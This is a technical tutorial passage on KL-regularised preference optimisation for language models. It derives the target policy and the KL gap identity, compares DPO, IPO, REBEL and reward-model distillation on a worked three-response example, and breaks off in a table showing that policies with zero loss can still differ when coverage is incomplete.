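# Off-policy reward regression for KL-regularised preference optimisation: when DPO, REBEL and related losses recover the intended policy

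## What do DPO, REBEL and PPO try to optimise?

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model that can already answer questions so that it gives good answers more often. Good answers are those that human raters or an automatic checker scored highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps: train a model to respond to users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

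Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) became the standard tool for the last step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented this general reinforcement-learning algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Two later methods replace its policy gradient with a regression. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) fits the language model's own probabilities to preference labels, while *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) fits them to differences in reward.

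Regression is attractive partly because an equation that holds for each individual response can, in principle, be fitted on responses that a different model generated earlier. But a regression can fit its data well and still produce the wrong policy. To determine when that happens, we need an exact definition of the right policy, and DPO, REBEL and PPO start from nearly the same one.

### A whole response as one action

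Here x is a prompt and y is a complete response. A policy π(y|x) is a model's distribution over responses to a prompt. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is a product of next-token probabilities. Its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which takes little compute to evaluate for any given text.

The theory mostly treats the whole response as a single action. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reasonable simplification because the only state is the text so far, and adding a token changes it deterministically. The problem then becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, picks one action and receives one reward. The number of possible actions is enormous and grows exponentially with the length of the response.

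The reward r(x,y) is a single number that rates the quality of a response. It may come from a program that checks a maths answer, from a fixed metric, or from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human comparisons. The reference policy π_ref is the model at the start of this stage, usually already fine-tuned on good example answers.

A toy case with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, is enough to check all the formulas below. The reference policy gives the responses probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. This policy's average reward is therefore 0.6, and it gives the best response, C, least often.

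### From comparisons to rewards

A rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident that it beats another answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to rewards. It sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal rewards, raters would prefer each one half the time. In the toy case, they would prefer C to B about 73% of the time and C to A about 88% of the time. Training a reward model means inferring rewards from such preferences. Developers collect pairs with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, then minimise the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), which is logistic regression on reward differences.

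Preferences depend only on the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would produce exactly the same preferences as 0, 1 and 2, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless here, because two rewards that differ by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy under the objective below.

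The model is still an assumption. Song and colleagues point out that it excludes cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the scalar reward as a modelling device and notes that real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the raters' instructions and expertise, and disagreement about values. The optimisation theory doesn't correct errors in r, so if r is wrong, even a perfect optimiser will find the wrong policy.

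### Reward minus a KL penalty

Why not just maximise the reward? In the toy case that would mean always answering C, which seems fine. But a learned reward is a proxy, and Lambert warns that optimisation against it is prone to over-optimisation: the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. So developers charge the policy for moving away from π_ref. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

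KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The KL-regularised objective is then

J(π) = E_x[ E_{y∼π} r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) ],

where E_x averages over prompts and β > 0 is the price of a unit of divergence. Gao and colleagues write 1/η for β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

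The KL term averages over the policy's own responses. Estimating it directly therefore requires fresh samples from π, as Song and colleagues emphasise, because a stored data set does not contain them. The term also restricts the policy's support, the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. If that set includes a response with zero probability under π_ref, the divergence is infinite and J(π) = −∞, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*.

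With β = 1, the policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 and incurs a KL penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.303, so J ≈ −0.303. The untrained reference policy has no penalty and J = 0.6, so always giving the best answer scores worse than not training at all. If β is halved, the ranking reverses, because always answering C now gives J ≈ 0.849. "Optimal" here therefore means optimal for J at a chosen β, and Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm can do very well on the regularised objective without achieving the highest plain reward.

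### The target policy and the gap from it

J has an exact maximiser, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Fix a prompt and write J_x for its contribution to J. Since r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J_x(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ].

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one. Its sum is the normaliser, or partition function,

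Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, the target policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The factor Z(x) does not depend on y, so it comes out of the sum as a constant:

J_x(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π*(·|x)).

The policy π no longer appears in the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, only when π = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser and its value is β log Z(x). Subtract J(π) from J(π*), average over prompts, and the result is the KL gap identity:

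J(π*) − J(π) = β E_x KL(π(·|x)‖π*(·|x)).

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the same result with any signal in place of the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s. It notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

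Here are the numbers for the toy case with β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(reward) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.215 | −0.844 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.467 | 0.156 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.318 | 1.156 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 2.326, so J(π*) should be log 2.326 ≈ 0.844. The target policy has an average reward of 1.103 and a divergence of 0.258 from π_ref, which gives J(π*) = 1.103 − 0.258 = 0.845 and agrees up to rounding. J(π*) exceeds J(π_ref) by 0.844 − 0.6 = 0.244, which matches KL(π_ref‖π*) = 0.422 − 0.062 − 0.116 = 0.244. For the policy that always answers C, the gap is 0.844 + 0.303 = 1.147, which matches its divergence from π*, log(1/0.318) ≈ 1.147.

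The target policy gives B the highest probability. C's probability more than triples, but it started at only 0.1 and stays below B's. With β = 0.5 the target becomes roughly (0.056, 0.332, 0.612), and with β = 5 it is (0.439, 0.429, 0.131), which is close to the reference policy. As Zhao describes, the target concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy supports as β approaches zero, and it approaches the reference policy as β becomes very large.

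The identity shows that any candidate policy π falls short of π* on J by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves a version that treats the response as a sequence of decisions rather than one action, in which the gap is the regularisation strength times the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The divergence is asymmetric and averages over responses from π, the policy under evaluation, whereas a regression loss averages over the training data. Relating the two requires an assumption about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses π will produce.

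Nobody can fill in the table for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. The algorithms differ in how they approach π* without computing Z(x).

### What PPO does at each step

PPO moves towards the target policy by repeated small updates. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and subtracts a penalty of β(log π − log π_ref) from each score. A network called the critic predicts the expected score as a baseline, and the advantage is the outcome minus this baseline. PPO then makes several passes of gradient ascent over the same batch. Its objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes any incentive to push that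 ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. According to Gao and colleagues, PPO for language models keeps four multi-billion-parameter networks in memory at once: the policy under training, the frozen π_ref, the reward model and the critic.

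### The anchor, the sampler and the trained policy

The trained policy is the one whose parameters change. The anchor policy is the one from which the KL penalty measures distance; it sits in the denominator of the log-ratio, log π(y|x) minus the anchor's log-probability of the same response. The sampling distribution μ is whatever produced the training responses. In the simplest set-up all three are the same model at the first step of training, which makes them easy to confuse. The methods treat them differently:

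| Method | Anchor policy | Source of the training responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO for RLHF | fixed π_ref | the latest checkpoint |
| DPO | fixed π_ref | a stored data set, ideally sampled from π_ref |
| REBEL | the latest checkpoint | one response of each pair from the latest checkpoint, the other from the same checkpoint or a stored data set |
| KLPO | the checkpoint that generated the response | that same checkpoint, possibly many updates old |

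In DPO, the reference policy is ideally the model that generated the preference data, but developers often reuse public data generated by another model. When that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, so that it at least resembles the model that generated them.

REBEL solves the same kind of problem as DPO, but in each round it replaces π_ref with the latest checkpoint, so its target policy changes from round to round.

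KLPO (KL-regularised policy optimisation) is Zhang's method, and it is designed so that the anchor and the sampler are the same. Zhang's motive is that the sampler and the trained policy rarely match in large training systems. Workers keep generating text with the last checkpoint they received while the learner continues to update. Even with identical parameters, the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software, because of quantisation (storing numbers at lower precision) and different numerical routines. Zhang's argument implies that some off-policy data is unavoidable, even when the algorithm is meant to be on-policy.

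The target policy π* depends on the anchor but not on the sampling distribution μ, which does not appear in J or Z. If the toy data set contains A and B in equal numbers and never C, π* still gives C a probability of 0.318. A method trained on those data has to get that probability from something other than an observed reward for C.

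## How do DPO and REBEL turn policy optimisation into regression?

Nobody can compute π* in full, but its formula also describes each response separately. Take the logarithm of both sides and multiply by β:

β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

Each response has one such equation. The left side is the policy's implicit reward, β times its log-ratio. In the toy case with β = 1, the target's implicit rewards are −0.844, 0.156 and 1.156, which are the true rewards minus log Z ≈ 0.844.

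The equation becomes a regression when we replace π* with the trainable policy π and adjust π's parameters until the two sides agree on the training responses. The equation for B is the same whether B came from the current policy, an old checkpoint or a person.

Policy gradients lack this property. J averages over the policy's own responses, so estimating its gradient from responses sampled from μ requires multiplying each one's contribution by an importance weight, π(y|x)/μ(y|x). This weight is a product of per-token ratios and can become extreme for long responses. Zhang compares the policy gradient with the regression gradient when the anchor is also the sampler. Both multiply the error in the equation above by the gradient of log π(y|x), but the policy gradient also multiplies by the importance weight. The regression instead fits the logarithm of that weight. The two gradients agree when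 π = μ, as at the start of training.

### Pairs remove the normaliser

The equation still contains log Z(x), and a loss on single responses would have to estimate it or absorb it somehow. DPO and REBEL avoid the problem by using two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other. Write

h_π(y₁,y₂) = log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]

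for the gap between the two log-ratios. The target policy then satisfies

β h_π*(y₁,y₂) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

For B and A, the left side is 0.156 + 0.844 = 1, which equals the difference between their rewards. If the equation holds for every pair of responses, it determines all the log-ratios up to a shared constant, and the constant follows because probabilities must sum to one.

The cancellation also follows from a property of variance. If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, the average squared error on pairs is twice the variance, over single draws, of the reward minus the implicit reward. β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect this variance. Zhang therefore classifies REBEL as the pairwise form of a regression in which every prompt has its own free intercept.

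### DPO: a logistic loss on preference labels

The Bradley–Terry model also depends only on reward differences. Substituting the pair equation into it gives

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β h_π*(y₁,y₂)),

which expresses the raters' choices through the target policy alone. DPO fits this formula by maximum likelihood. For each stored pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β h_π(y_w,y_l)).

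This is the same logistic regression that trains a reward model, with βh_π in place of the difference between two reward scores. Computing it requires four log-probabilities, two from π and two from π_ref, and no sampling.

To check that the minimiser is right, suppose many raters compare the same two responses and a fraction p prefers y₁. With d = βh_π(y₁,y₂), the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1−p) log σ(−d). Its derivative is σ(d) − p, so the loss is smallest when σ(d) = p. For B against A, p = σ(1) ≈ 0.731 and the minimum is at d = 1, which is the reward difference.

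Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adding a constant for each prompt turns any reward function into an equivalent one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The constant is −β log Z(x), as in the toy case.

Real raters may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case DPO has no true r to recover. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO still has the same optimum as the two-stage procedure of fitting a Bradley–Terry reward and then maximising J exactly. Their result requires a best-fitting reward to exist, which rules out cases where the fit pushes some rewards to infinity. So in theory DPO is no better or worse than the two-stage procedure, and both inherit any errors in the best-fitting reward.

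The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β σ(−βh_π(y_w,y_l)) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

A descent step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. The weight σ(−βh_π) is close to one when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and close to zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

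### IPO: a squared loss on the same labels

The requirement that the best-fitting reward be finite often fails. Suppose every rater in the data prefers y₁ to y₂. Then p = 1, but no finite d gives σ(d) = 1, so the DPO loss keeps falling as d grows. At the optimum, π(y₂|x) = 0 for any β, so the KL penalty has no effect. This is likely with finite data. If 80% of raters would prefer y₁ but the data set contains only one or two judgements of the pair, those judgements may well be unanimous.

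Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) to deal with this. IPO keeps the KL-regularised objective but uses a different reward, the probability of beating a random draw from μ:

p(y ≻ μ | x) = E_{y′∼μ} P(y ≻ y′ | x).

This reward exists even if the preferences contain cycles, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore keeps its force however lopsided the labels are. The pair equation becomes

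h_π*(y,y′) = [p(y ≻ μ | x) − p(y′ ≻ μ | x)] / β,

where β is their τ. The obvious loss is the squared difference between the two sides.

But the data contain only labels, 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if not, rather than these win probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the difference in win probabilities with the raw label changes the average loss only by a constant that doesn't depend on π. This is surprising because the average label for a pair is P(y ≻ y′), which generally doesn't equal that difference. The replacement works because h_π is a term for y minus a term for y′, and y and y′ are independent draws from μ. After averaging over opponents, the labels affect the loss only through how often each response wins against μ overall.

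Each labelled pair then counts twice, with a target of 1/β for h_π(y_w,y_l) and a target of 0 for the same pair in reverse order. Reversing the order only flips the sign of h_π, so the two squares combine, up to scale and a constant, into

L_IPO = (h_π(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β))².

The target for the gap is now a finite number that shrinks as β grows. Suppose there are two responses, the first is always preferred, and π_ref and μ are both uniform. The win probabilities are then 3/4 and 1/4, and IPO's optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)). This is about 0.622 at β = 1 and approaches 0.5 as β grows, whereas DPO gives the preferred response probability 1 at every β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with three responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 optimisation steps, DPO had converged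 to always giving the top response for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. The simulation used policies with three parameters rather than language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size.

But IPO targets a different policy from π*. In the toy case with μ = π_ref, the win probabilities of A, B and C are 0.369, 0.592 and 0.783. At β = 1, IPO's target is (0.434, 0.434, 0.131), which is much closer to π_ref than π* = (0.215, 0.467, 0.318) is, because IPO's rewards span 0.41 instead of 2. The same β therefore gives a much stronger effective KL penalty in IPO than in DPO.

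The sampling distribution μ also affects which policy IPO converges to, even with unlimited data. If μ produced C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, B's advantage over A in win probability would shrink from 0.223 to 0.166, because both would mostly be losing to C. π* is independent of μ only when the reward is, and IPO's reward depends on μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, μ and π_ref, so the effect of μ can be separated from that of π_ref.

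### REBEL: a squared loss on reward differences

A label records which response won but not by how much. When a reward model or an automatic checker supplies actual numbers, we can fit the pair equation directly. This is what REBEL does, with the latest checkpoint π_t as the anchor. Let h_t be the gap between log-ratios with π_t in the denominators instead of π_ref. The loss on a pair is

L_REBEL = (β h_t(y,y′) − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)])².

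Gao and colleagues point out that online versions of DPO and IPO take a reward model's scores and reduce them to win-or-lose labels, whereas REBEL keeps the scores as regression targets. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose a reward function r, a class of policies, a base distribution μ and a number η = 1/β. Gao and colleagues call η the learning rate, but it controls the strength of the KL penalty and is separate from the step size of the optimiser.
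2. Initialise the policy π₀, normally at π_ref.
3. For each round t = 0, …, T − 1, draw prompts x. For each prompt, sample one response y from the current policy π_t and another response y′ from μ.
4. Score both responses with r.
5. Find the parameters that minimise the sum of L_REBEL over this round's pairs. The resulting policy is π_{t+1}, which becomes both the anchor and the sampler of y in the next round.

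In practice, step 5 is ordinary gradient descent with the AdamW optimiser. The anchor stays at π_t throughout the round, even though the trained policy moves away from it after the first gradient step. If the regression were perfect, π_{t+1}(y|x) would equal π_t(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), the target policy for that round.

In step 3, sampling y from π_t ensures that the data include the kinds of response the current policy gives, which matters for the guarantees that Gao and colleagues prove. They allow y to come from another distribution that covers π_t, but the bound is then weaker. There is more freedom in choosing μ, which supplies the other response. If μ is π_t, both responses come from the current policy and REBEL is fully online. If μ is a stored data set, such as the answers used for fine-tuning, REBEL is a hybrid of online and offline training. A good μ adds responses that the current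 policy should produce but rarely does.

Gao and colleagues used μ = π_t in most of their experiments. In one set of runs, they instead generated five responses per prompt from π_t and kept the best and worst, which widened the reward difference within each pair. They did this for the entire data set at the start of each round. By the end of the round, the policy was training on responses from a checkpoint many gradient steps old, so even online REBEL does some off-policy training.

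### Reward-model distillation: the same loss with a fixed anchor

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the same squared loss but keep the anchor at π_ref and take the pairs from a stored data set:

L_distil = (β h_π(y₁,y₂) − [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])².

Here r is usually a reward model already trained on preference data, and the same response pairs can be reused for distillation, which needs no labels. The reward model scores the pairs once, in parallel. This takes much less time than generating new text, so training looks almost the same as in DPO. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy because it isn't needed after training. In DPO, the policy is its own reward model, so the two must be the same size.

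Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy minimising this loss also maximises J if π_ref can produce every response and the data cover every pair. Their theorem assumes finite rewards but not the Bradley–Terry model. Distillation also avoids the unbounded gaps that unanimous labels cause in DPO, because the reward model's finite scores give every pair a finite target.

Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as a special case of distillation in which the preferred response has reward 1 and the rejected one 0. The formulas match if the β in distillation is twice the β in IPO. But their theorem assumes a fixed reward for each response, and here a response that wins one comparison and loses another would have two rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't give IPO's target, which still comes from the averaging over μ.

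### Which methods are offline?

In this table, the population target is the policy that minimises the loss when the data are unlimited and cover every response, and the model is flexible enough to fit them.

| | Supervision | Loss on one pair | Anchor | Sampling distribution | Population target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | preference labels | −log σ(βh_π(y_w,y_l)) | fixed π_ref | both responses from a stored data set | π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the Bradley–Terry reward |
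| IPO | preference labels | (h_π(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β))² | fixed π_ref | both responses from a stored data set, as independent draws from μ | π_ref exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β)/Z |
| REBEL | numerical rewards | (βh_t(y,y′) − reward difference)² | latest checkpoint π_t | y from π_t, y′ from μ | π_t exp(r/β)/Z, a new target each round |
| Reward-model distillation | scores from a fixed reward model | (βh_π(y₁,y₂) − reward difference)² | fixed π_ref | both responses from a stored data set | π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the reward model's score |

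DPO, IPO and reward-model distillation are offline by design. Developers collect the pairs once, and the policy generates nothing during training. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO and IPO as purely offline algorithms that work only with preference data sets. The paper adds online exploration to DPO before comparing it with a method that gathers new feedback.

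REBEL is online by design, even with a stored μ, because y still comes from the latest checkpoint. It becomes offline only if developers stop sampling from new checkpoints and keep training on an old batch. If they also fix the anchor at π_ref, they are running reward-model distillation. DPO can likewise be made online. As a baseline, Gao and colleagues ran an iterative DPO that labels fresh pairs with a reward model and then applies the ordinary DPO loss. Whether training is offline therefore depends on where the pairs come from, not on the formula for the loss.

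### One gradient step on A and B

Suppose the toy policy has one adjustable score for each response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. It starts at π_ref = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), β is 1, and the training pair is B and A. All the log-ratios start at zero, so the gap h between B and A does too. With respect to the scores, ∇log π(B) − ∇log π(A) is +1 for B, −1 for A and 0 for C.

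The reward difference is 1, so the REBEL loss is (h − 1)² and its slope at h = 0 is −2. A step of size 0.1 adds 0.2 to B's score and subtracts 0.2 from A's. This raises h to 0.4, and after renormalisation the policy is (0.410, 0.490, 0.100). Reward-model distillation takes the same step if its reward model is accurate, because π_t is π_ref in the first round.

DPO and IPO need a label, so suppose the rater preferred B:

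| Loss | Slope at h = 0 | h after the step | Policy after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL or distillation | −2 | 0.4 | (0.410, 0.490, 0.100) |
| IPO | −1 | 0.2 | (0.455, 0.445, 0.101) |
| DPO | −0.5 | 0.1 | (0.477, 0.422, 0.100) |

The sizes of these steps are of little use for comparing the methods, because rescaling a loss or changing the step size would alter them. Where each method stops matters more. About 27% of raters would prefer A, and a DPO step on their label would move the policy just as far in the opposite direction. Averaged over raters, DPO's slope is −0.231 at h = 0 and reaches zero at h = 1, the gap that REBEL fits. IPO's average slope reaches zero at h = 0.231 if the data contain A and B in equal numbers. If the data contain only one label for the pair, and it favours B, DPO's slope never reaches zero.

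Repeated REBEL steps on this one pair, with the anchor held fixed, bring h to 1 and the loss to zero. The policy is then (0.285, 0.621, 0.094). B is 2.17 times as likely as A, as in π*, but C has probability 0.094 instead of the 0.318 it has under π*.

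## When does zero loss identify the intended policy?

The regression on A and B reached zero loss with the wrong policy, so further training on that pair would have changed nothing. A perfect fit guarantees the target policy only if the data and the model meet certain conditions.

### When the data reach every response

The simplest case is a loss on single responses with Z(x) known exactly. Define the residual of a response as the error in its equation:

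e_π(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y) + β log Z(x).

Substituting the formula for π* reduces this to β log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)], so the residual measures how far π is from the target on that response. The loss is

L(π) = E_μ[ e_π(x,y)² ] / (2β),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from the sampling distribution μ.

Zhang proves that L(π) = 0 exactly when π = π*, under two conditions. The model class must contain π* (realisability), and μ must give positive probability to every response in the anchor's support, for every prompt. Realisability means that some parameter setting makes every residual zero, so zero loss is attainable. Conversely, an average of squares is zero only if each square with positive weight is zero. Every response in the support has positive weight, so if the loss is zero, π and π* agree on all of them. Since π* sums to one over these responses,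 π gives no probability to any other response.

Without realisability, zero loss may be impossible, and the available policy with the lowest loss is not necessarily the best available policy for J. Zero loss is easy to achieve when coverage fails, but many policies may achieve it.

The theorem doesn't require μ to resemble π*, π_ref or the current policy. Zhang also allows any fixed positive weight on each response. For example, dividing each response's loss by its length leaves the zero-loss policy unchanged, although a 100-token response then contributes ten times as much loss as a 1,000-token response with the same residual. Such weights matter when the model can't reach zero loss and has to accept larger errors on some responses to reduce errors on others.

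### Why the loss needs no importance weights

A response's equation and residual do not depend on its source. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, 2026) use this to train on a single buffer of another model's solutions, old responses and fresh responses, without storing the probability each response had under the model that generated it. They add that although each response's target is independent of its source, the average loss is not, because the source determines which responses appear and how often.

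All of this assumes a fixed anchor. In KLPO, each response's anchor is the checkpoint that generated it, so different checkpoints have different targets. Zhang proves that if two distinct checkpoints with full support both contribute data, no policy brings their combined loss to zero.

With the average over prompts left out, the regression gradient and the policy gradient differ only by the importance weight:

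∇L = E_μ[ e_π ∇log π ],

−∇J = E_μ[ (π/μ) e_π ∇log π ].

The second line comes from differentiating J. The gradient is the average, over responses sampled from π, of ∇log π times the difference between the reward and the implicit reward. Subtracting the constant β log Z(x) from that difference leaves the average unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero under π. Rewriting the result as an average over μ introduces the ratio π/μ.

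At π* every residual is zero, so both gradients vanish however we weight the responses, and the regression can drop the importance weight without changing the optimum. Away from π* the two gradients can differ greatly. If π gives each token of a 1,000-token response 1.01 times the probability that μ does, the importance weight is about 21,000, while its logarithm is 9.95. The regression also keeps correcting responses that the policy has almost stopped producing. A response with probability 0.5 under μ and 0.01 under π has a weight of 0.02 in the policy gradient and 1 in the regression.

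### The two routes to a consistent update

Could some other combination of weights, baselines and penalties work just as well? Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, answer this for updates of the form

E_μ[ ω(y) A(y) ∇log π(y|x) ].

Here ω is any weight, which may depend on the policy, and A is a return minus a baseline b(x). The return is the reward, or the reward minus the implicit reward if the method has a KL penalty. An update is consistent if it is zero at the optimal policy, so training stays at the optimum once it gets there. This is a weak requirement, since a consistent update needn't match the true gradient at any other policy.

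Their Proposition 1 leaves only two candidates. The first is an importance weight ω on the whole response, which must be proportional to π*/μ at the optimum. The second is available only with a KL penalty and requires the baseline at the optimum to equal β log Z(x), the value of J that the optimal policy achieves on that prompt. Without a KL penalty, the importance weight may take any value on responses whose reward equals the baseline.

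When the whole response is one action, the proof takes a few lines. Give each response its own adjustable score, as in the toy case. The update to the score of y is then

μ(y)ω(y)A(y) − π*(y)m,

where m is the sum of μωA over all responses. A consistent update therefore needs μ(y)ω(y)A(y) = π*(y)m for every y. With a KL penalty, the reward minus π*'s implicit reward is β log Z(x) for every response, so A(y) is the same number throughout, β log Z(x) − b(x). If that number is zero, the update vanishes for any ω, including ω = 1. If it isn't, we can divide by it, and ω has to be proportional to π*/μ.

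In the toy case, β log Z is 0.844. If we instead used the reference policy's average reward, 0.6, as the baseline, every response would have an advantage of 0.244 even at π*, and an unweighted update would pull the policy away from π* towards the responses in the data. If we drop the KL penalty, the optimal policy always answers C, and no baseline makes an unweighted update consistent on data that include A and B. The baseline would have to be 0 for A and 1 for B, but it can have only one value per prompt.

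Proposition 1 states necessary conditions, and Cao and colleagues then show that both routes are consistent. They set importance weighting aside because the variance of the weights typically grows exponentially with response length. For the baseline route, they take several responses to the same prompt and use the mean of reward minus implicit reward as the baseline. At π* this difference equals β log Z(x) for every response, so the mean does too, whatever μ is. The resulting update is proportional to the gradient of the variance of this difference. Pairwise squared regression with a fixed anchor minimises the same variance, so it also takes the baseline route.

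This argument needs deterministic transitions, meaning that the text so far and the next token determine the next state. Ordinary text generation qualifies, but a model that calls tools may not. Suppose a search tool returns a good or a bad page with equal probability, and the model then writes one of two answers, P or Q. Either answer earns 2 after a good page and 0 after a bad one. The choice of answer doesn't affect the reward, so the optimal policy is π_ref, which we can assume picks each answer half the time. But suppose the stored data contain P 90% of the time.

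The group mean at the optimum is 1, so the advantage is +1 after a good page and −1 after a bad one. The update raises the probability of P after good pages and lowers it after bad ones, although neither change improves J. These errors arise because the advantage includes the effect of chance events before the model's answer. If P and Q were equally common in the data, as they would be under the optimal policy, the errors would cancel.

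Zhang also points out that the target itself can be impossible to reach. At β = 1, applying the formula for π* to the whole sequence of events would make good pages about 7.4 times as common as bad ones, and no policy can do that if the tool decides which page to return.

### Pairs must form a connected graph

DPO, REBEL and reward-model distillation don't need Z(x), but they pay for this with weaker information, because each comparison determines only a difference. Write

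g(y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The squared loss on a pair is (g(y) − g(y′))², which is zero when g has the same value on both responses. If the data include every pair, zero loss makes g constant over the support, so π = π*.

Usually the data compare only some of the pairs. For a given prompt, we can represent these comparisons as a graph with a vertex for each response in the anchor's support and an edge between any two responses that the data compare. Zero loss makes g equal at both ends of every edge, so if the graph is connected, g is constant across all the responses and π = π*, as before. With N responses, N − 1 comparisons are enough if they connect all the responses.

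Now suppose the graph falls into K disconnected groups. Within each group the relative probabilities match those of π*, but no comparison says how much probability the group as a whole should have. The K totals must sum to one, which leaves K − 1 free parameters. A response that no comparison includes is a group of its own. If m_k is the total that π gives to group k and m*_k is the total under π*, the KL gap identity gives the exact cost on this prompt:

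J(π*) − J(π) = β Σ_k m_k log(m_k / m*_k).

The condition also applies to DPO under the Bradley–Terry model with unlimited labels for each compared pair, because the average DPO loss on a pair is then smallest at the true reward difference. It isn't enough for IPO, whose derivation requires the two responses to be independent draws from μ.

One stored pair per prompt is far from enough to identify the policy. If N responses are possible, the policy on that prompt has N − 1 free parameters. A single comparison determines one of them, leaving N − 1 groups of responses and N − 2 free parameters.

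REBEL does better in principle because one response in each pair comes from the latest checkpoint. Even if the other is always the same stored answer, the graph links that answer to every response the checkpoint can generate. The graph is therefore connected, though observing every link would take unlimited samples.

### What happens when C is missing

Training only on A and B leaves two groups, {A, B} and {C}, and one free parameter, π(C). The loss is zero whenever π(B)/π(A) = 0.8e ≈ 2.175, whatever π(C) is. All of these policies fit the data perfectly:

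| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.312 | 0.678 | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| 0.285 | 0.621 | 0.094 | 0.702 |
| 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 0.844 |
| 0.126 | 0.274 | 0.600 | 0.676 |
| 0.031 | 0.069 | 0.900 | 0.099 |

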